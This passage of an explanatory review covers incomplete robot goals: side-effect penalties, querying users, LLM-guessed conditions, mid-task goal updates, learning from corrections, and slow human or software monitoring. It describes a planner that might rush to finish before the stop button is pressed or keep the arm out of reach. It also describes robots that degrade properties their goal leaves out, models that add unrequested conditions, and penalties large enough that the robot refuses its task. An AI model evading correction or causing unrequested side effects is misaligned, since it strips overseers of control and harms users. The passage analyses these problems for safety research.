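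Even with a good baseline and measure, the strength of the penalty can be hard to set. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for delivering the coffee and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 20 steps and breaks a vase, while the detour takes 26 and leaves the vase intact. The measure counts changed objects. Any delivery changes three, and breaking the vase adds a fourth.

| λ | Direct route | Detour | Do nothing | Robot's choice |
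|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 0 | direct route |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | detour |
| 9 | −6 | −3 | 0 | do nothing |

The robot makes the detour only if λ is between 6 and 8. If a delivery had to change five objects, no value of λ would work, because any penalty large enough to save the vase would also make the robot refuse the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it operates, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but the guarantee is only useful if the measure detects the changes that matter.

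### Asking which side effects are acceptable

The user could also tell the robot which changes are fine. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but not locked ones, such as the state of a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

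In their example, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The others involve opening a door, and two of them also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. Asking about every object would be tedious, so the robot looks for the questions that matter:

1. It finds the fastest plan it could use if every unknown feature were free. This plan crosses the carpet.
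2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves the first box and opens the door.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of the features it has found, until no new ones appear. This gives four plans. A third box and another door appear in none of them, so the robot never needs to ask about those.
4. It chooses a question about k of the remaining features, where k is the most it may ask about at once.

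To choose, the robot compares each question with the best alternative of the same size, under the answers that make the difference largest. This difference is the question's maximum regret, and the robot asks the question for which it is smallest. Suppose, with invented figures, that the carpet route takes 10 steps. Opening the door and moving the first box takes 14, or 15 with the second box, and opening the door alone takes 20. A long route that changes nothing takes 30. If the robot can ask about two features, three of its possible questions compare as follows:

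| Question | What the user would actually allow in the worst case | Result of this question | Result of the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | door and first box | 20 steps | 14 steps | 6 |
| Carpet and first box | door and first box | 30 steps | 14 steps | 16 |
| Door and first box | carpet | 30 steps | 10 steps | 20 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. This method chooses questions by the possible gain from a better plan, whereas Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying picks the feature that a user seems to have neglected in demonstrations.

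Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. The robot could ask one question before it moved, and a carpet-free route always existed. The algorithm's questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search in every case, and it found them faster. A simpler method picks one promising plan at a time and adds every feature that plan would change to the question. It did about as well when the question was short. Random questions did well when they covered nearly all ten carpets. The algorithm's advantage was largest when it could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

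Sometimes the robot starts with no acceptable plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers this case. Its algorithm is designed to have the robot ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

This approach handles many omissions well because the robot protects the carpet even if the user doesn't think of it. A poorly chosen question wastes time but doesn't make the robot less safe, since the robot still changes only what the user has allowed. But the approach depends on the robot's model of its actions, which Zhang and colleagues assume is complete. If neither the user nor the robot knows that heat will loosen a mug's handle, the robot won't ask about it.

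The rule is also too strict for tasks that involve chance, because it forbids any plan with even a tiny probability of changing a locked or unknown feature. An arm that might spill coffee once in a thousand trips could find no acceptable way to carry it across a table with a laptop on it. If the user marks the laptop's condition as free to change, the laptop loses all protection. A limit on the probability of a spill would suit the coffee task better.

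Yes-or-no answers can also be too crude. The user may not mind an open door if the robot closes it afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues tried adding this option, the simpler method in their tests asked whether the robot could open the door and whether it had to close it afterwards. Their own algorithm asked about the door and the carpet. Closing the door took only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet was more useful than knowing whether the door could stay open.

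### Guessing the missing conditions

A language model could save the user these questions by working out what they left unsaid, but models added unwanted conditions to goals in an experiment by Sikes and Sreedharan. The researchers created 500 planning problems in five standard domains, including stacking blocks and controlling rovers. Each goal had two to six conditions, and the robot's copy was missing one to five of them. The simulated user had two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, and a plan that would work only if those beliefs were true.

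The language model received the incomplete goal, the user's plan, and both versions of the starting situation. It then had to list the complete goal. An answer was fully correct only if it included every condition and added none. None of the models asked for clarification on its own. In a second test, the researchers told each model to ask questions, and another model, Deepseek, answered them with the true goal in front of it. These are simple averages of the results for the five domains, using one of two wordings of the prompt:

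| Model | Hidden conditions found | Fully correct goals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, without questions | 39% | 18% |
| Gemma, with questions | 54% | 24% |
| Qwen, without questions | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen, with questions | 55% | 24% |

Finding most of the hidden conditions was often not enough to produce a fully correct goal. On the rover problems, Qwen found 75% of them without asking questions, but only 52% of its goals were fully correct. The wording of the prompt also affected results. On one set of delivery problems, 16% of Gemma's goals were fully correct when the prompt stated outright that the robot's goal was incomplete, compared with 31% under the other wording.

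The questions helped less than they might have, even though Deepseek had the answers and often listed the missing conditions. At other times its replies misled the model that produced the questions, for example by stating that the robot's list of goals was already complete. A real user might answer more sensibly but wouldn't have a full list of their own goals to consult.

The results may not carry over closely to a kitchen, because common sense is little help in deciding which block belongs on top of which but helps a lot with coffee and laptops. Gemma and Qwen were also fairly small, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. On the other hand, a household robot may have a harder task, because its user would rarely give it a complete plan and a description of everything the user wrongly believes.

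A guessed goal therefore needs its own check. The original goal was incomplete, but everything in it came from the user, whereas a guess may add conditions that nobody asked for, and the robot will work to satisfy them. If the model guesses that the user wants the laptop closed, the arm may close it during a video call. A guess that only restricts the robot, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop, is usually less dangerous, though too many restrictions can make the task impossible.

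Guessing what the goal leaves out helps the user check it, because it turns an omission, which is hard to notice, into a specific line that the user can accept or reject. But people tend to approve what they read, so they may accept wrong guesses. A screen could reduce this risk by showing guessed lines separately from the user's own and leaving them switched off until the user accepts them, at least when those lines tell the robot to do something extra.

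## Changing the goal while the robot works

If a robot's arm passes 20 centimetres from a user's face and makes them flinch, they can add a minimum distance to the goal. Revising the goal repeatedly could therefore correct omissions that become apparent only when the robot acts, if the user notices them in time and the robot correctly infers what to change from the user's response.

### Goals for the next few seconds

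In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot sacrifices the properties its goal leaves out. They also study a version in which the user checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the goal, replaces it or switches the robot off. Between checks, the robot does whatever raises its score on the current goal. Each goal can still mention only some of the properties the user cares about.

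Without further assumptions, a user who wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be should switch the robot off immediately (Proposition 3). For any goal, a robot could raise a property the goal mentions at a tiny rate ε while lowering one it omits at the rate 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, the coffee arm gains 0.01 points of speed and loses 100 points of laptop distance every second. The model allows this because the goal's score still goes up. However short the interval between updates, some value of ε leaves the user worse off before they can react. The user can be sure of avoiding harm only if the robot never starts, in which case it also brings no benefit.

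Such a robot destroys far more than it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot lowers an omitted property only to free up some of the shared resource, and it uses everything it frees on the properties in its goal. An efficient arm may pass close to the laptop to save time, but it won't swing over the laptop for no reason.

The user also has to name the right properties. The model measures how much the user currently cares about property i by its sensitivity:

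sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is how fast the true value U rises with the property, and the denominator is how fast the property uses up the shared resource. Sensitivity is therefore the value the user gains per unit of resource from spending a little more on that property. In the earlier coffee example, where the squares of four scores can add up to at most 100, the sensitivity of each property is 1/(2sᵢ), so the user gains most from spending more on the properties with the lowest scores.

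Theorem 3 covers a goal that names the most sensitive properties and scores them as the user would if everything else stayed the same. Within some region around the current state, every efficient change that raises the goal's score also raises the true value, because the robot moves resources from what the user values less to what they value more. But as the robot works, the ranking of properties by sensitivity changes, and the old goal becomes unreliable.

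By Proposition 4, repeated updates are guaranteed to bring improvement as long as the robot's fastest rate of change, multiplied by the time between updates, is too small to take the world out of that region. In the coffee example, suppose speed and steadiness start at 3 each, and laptop distance and quietness at 6.4 each. The goal names speed and steadiness, so the robot raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally.

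| Rise in speed and steadiness before the next update | Speed and steadiness, each | Laptop distance and quietness, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

If the robot raises the two scores by 1 between updates, the user can stop it at 5, the best possible state. If it raises them by 4, it passes the best state and leaves the user worse off than at the start before they can respond.

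### What the guarantee asks of the user and the robot

If a physical arm moves at half a metre per second and the user takes one second to notice a problem and press stop, the arm travels 50 centimetres in that time. A 30-centimetre clearance from the laptop is then too small to meet the speed condition. At 10 centimetres per second, the arm travels only 10 centimetres, and the user has time to spare. The robot must move more slowly if the user takes longer to react.

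Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not hinder the user's ability to adjust the goal. In their model it never does, because the robot pursues each goal as if it were permanent and accepts the next one without resistance. But if a planner can predict the user's corrections and a stop would lower its score, its best plan may be to finish before the user reaches the button, or to carry the cup along the side of the table where the user can't reach the arm. The designer has to rule out such plans separately, because a goal about coffee includes nothing about the button.

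The theorem also requires a lot of the user, who must see the complete state at every update and know how much they care about each property. In the model, goals are incomplete because each one can hold only a limited number of properties. Real users may also have forgotten the laptop or never thought about it. Watching the arm can remind them, but the theorem assumes they need no reminder.

Two other assumptions fit household robots badly. The first is that the true value changes smoothly, so a small step does little harm, but one splash can ruin a laptop. The second is that the robot is efficient, which rules out dropping a cup, but real robot arms often do that.

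Even if all the conditions hold, improvement can stop too early. Suppose that speed, steadiness and laptop distance each score 4 and quietness scores 7.2, for a true value of 19.2. The user would trade some quietness for more of the others. If a goal can name only two properties, the robot may lower the third low score instead of quietness, leaving the user slightly worse off.

Proposition 5 avoids this by combining updates with the earlier idea of leaving unmentioned properties unchanged. At each update, the user names the property they currently care about most and the one they care about least. If they care least about quietness, the robot may make more noise to improve the property they care about most, but it must leave every other property unchanged.

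| Update | Goal names | Speed | Steadiness | Laptop distance | Quietness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| 1 | speed, quietness | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | speed, steadiness | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 19.8 |
| 3 | laptop distance, quietness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In the example, the process reaches the best state in three updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it converges on the best state in general, but they acknowledge that it needs the assumptions of both approaches, each of which is hard to put into practice.

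### Learning the wrong lesson from a push

Real users push the robot's arm or say something rather than give it a new function, so software has to work out how the goal should change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when the user's reason for pushing isn't among the robot's features.

In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm a little closer to the table. An ordinary learning rule updates the weights as follows:

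new weights = old weights − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Φ_planned is the list of feature totals for the path the robot had planned, Φ_pushed is the same list for the path after the push, and α sets how fast the robot learns. The weights are penalties, so the rule lowers a feature's weight if the push increased that feature and raises it if the push reduced it. The robot therefore learns to carry cups closer to the table, which she never asked for.

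The method in the paper first estimates whether the push was about a feature the robot has:

1. The robot calculates how the push changed a feature, such as height above the table.
2. It finds the gentlest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount.
3. It compares the two. If the person pushed about as gently as possible, they probably meant to change that feature. If a much gentler push would have done the same, they probably had something else in mind.
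4. It converts this comparison into a probability that the correction was relevant, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It learns in full if the correction was certainly relevant, not at all if it was certainly irrelevant, and by an amount in between if it is unsure.

The comparison in the third step is

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, and k is the number of joints the person can push on, seven for this arm. To use made-up numbers, suppose the woman pushes sideways with a strength of 10, and a downward push of 2 would have lowered the arm just as much. Then β is 7/(2(100 − 4)), or about 0.04. If she had wanted the arm lower and pushed down with a strength of 2.5, β would be about 1.6.

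Bobu and colleagues tested the estimate on pushes from 12 people, who each tried to correct the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from themselves. They then calculated what the robot would have inferred with and without the relevant feature. β was close to zero for pushes about a missing feature and significantly higher for the rest. Pushes about a missing feature still changed other features noticeably, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned the wrong things from them.

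In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. On those tasks, the new method kept the arm's feature totals significantly closer to those of the desired path. On the other tasks, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method but didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task as they wanted.

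That last result makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning something false. After the woman's push, the robot no longer drifts towards the table, but it still has no measure of its distance from her. So it will come just as close on the next trip, and she will have to push it again. Bobu and colleagues say that ideally the robot would also identify the missing feature.

The method can also miss the problem. Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2020 extension of this work that a known feature may happen to explain a correction fairly well, and the robot then treats the mismatch as slight clumsiness on the person's part. This becomes more likely as the robot gets more features, since more of them can fit any given push.

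### Adding the missing feature

Low confidence can at least prompt the robot to ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the missing feature by guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. For the laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the keyboard and moves it away, repeating this a few times. A neural network learns to compute a number that falls along each movement, and the robot adds that number to its reward function.

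A user could also correct the robot by moving an object instead of the arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) notes that if a laptop is moved and the robot's motion stays the same, only the laptop can explain the correction. Pushing the arm, by contrast, changes many features at once.

Words can name the feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits the robot's set of features after a correction in ordinary language. Suppose a robot that tracks its distance to a bowl is carrying coffee, and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX uses a language model, GPT-4o, to make up to three kinds of edit:

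1. **Add.** The model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalize.** The model works out the purpose of the correction and widens features to match. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices, so the feature also covers a phone.
3. **Mask.** The model looks at each feature in turn and removes those that don't matter, such as distance to the bowl.

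In FLEX, the user's language determines only which features the robot uses. The robot learns the weights of those features from demonstrations, so if a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the words "even further" have no effect.

In seven grid-world scenarios, each needing a different combination of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. ALGAE, which only adds features, scored between 0.59 and 1. MFE, which starts with a long list of features and only removes them, scored between 0.43 and 1. The researchers also ran each kind of edit separately 105 times and found errors in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalizations and 3.8% of removals. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one error.

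Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then used all three systems. They used each system for one of three simulated tasks: carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile ones. Participants typed five corrections per task. Before each correction, they could replay the robot's current path and the path it should have taken. After each one, the robot updated its reward function. After each task, participants rated the system on a seven-point scale.

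| Rating | FLEX compared with ALGAE | FLEX compared with MFE |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task as the user wanted | higher (p = 0.035) | no significant difference |
| Understood what the user wanted | higher (p = 0.006) | higher (p = 0.031) |
| Avoided unintended changes | higher (p = 0.047) | not quite significant (p = 0.074) |
| Easy to use | no significant difference | no significant difference |
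| Worked with the user | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence. This is good evidence that ordinary people's wording is clear enough for the system to use. It is weaker evidence about what people leave out, because participants were shown the correct path, which users at home are not, and only had to describe the difference.

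The coffee sequence also includes a case in which watching the robot doesn't help. In the fourth round, a phone is so close to the laptop that an arm avoiding the laptop also avoids the phone, so the user sees a good path and has nothing to correct. In the fifth round, the laptop is gone, and none of the robot's features keeps the coffee away from the phone. Someone who read the list of features in the fourth round could have noticed that it included only the laptop, so a written goal is useful even to a user who watches every trip.

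FLEX's edits also need checking. According to the paper, the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones. A wrong generalization may make the arm detour around a calculator, which is usually harmless, but a wrong removal can leave the laptop unprotected. The robot should therefore show the user any proposed removal and wait for approval.

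The robot must also apply a revision quickly for it to help during the current trip. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) describes a system that lets users tell a moving robot about areas to avoid, such as a coffee spill. A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image, and the software updates the existing safety controller instead of computing a new one. A policy that needs millions of simulated steps of retraining can't adapt during the trip.

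### When the user reacts too late

People who supervise robots often wait before they step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each watch 64 trials of a robot arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes, and push the arm if it was about to make a mistake. Without help, one version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and another in 25%.

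| | More capable robot | Less capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Path remaining at first correction, with direct movements | 14% | 5% |

People caught most of the failures, but on average only after the arm had covered 86% to 95% of its path. That was early enough here because the mistake happened only when the arm put the shape down. A correction that late would be useless if the arm carried coffee over a laptop halfway along its path. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the less capable robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail.

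In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices looked for obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped moving. One participant with some experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck, but a robot with a misaligned goal may move smoothly and make steady progress, with no obvious sign of trouble. If a user takes 10 seconds to react, a robot arm must move no faster than 3 centimetres per second to travel at most 30 centimetres in that time.

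Many household accidents allow much less time. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 438 generated and simulated videos of household robots doing something dangerous. They marked when the danger became visible and the point of no return, and set the deadline for stepping in at 200 milliseconds before that point. They write that such hazards typically unfold within one second.

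Software could watch instead, but the models in this test were unreliable. The best one raised the alarm between the first visible sign and the deadline in only 22% of the videos, and too early in 54%. Pu and colleagues' own system took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a monitor that checks for common dangers won't account for this user's dislike of having an arm 20 centimetres from their face.

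Revising the goal therefore does little to prevent an irreversible harm the first time it occurs. It also takes up the user's time. Wang and colleagues' participants had time to watch the robot closely because they had nothing else to do, and they believed they would earn more if it succeeded. Someone who has to watch every coffee trip that closely might save little time by having the robot make it.

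Some damage can't be seen while it happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's user sees the whole state, but in their example of software that recommends online content, the designers can easily measure advertising revenue and find it extremely hard to measure the community's well-being. Similarly, if a robot arm grips a mug slightly too hard on every trip, a crack may grow inside the handle for weeks. The user sees coffee arrive safely each morning and corrects nothing, so a learning method that treats the lack of a correction as approval will count every trip as evidence that the grip is right.
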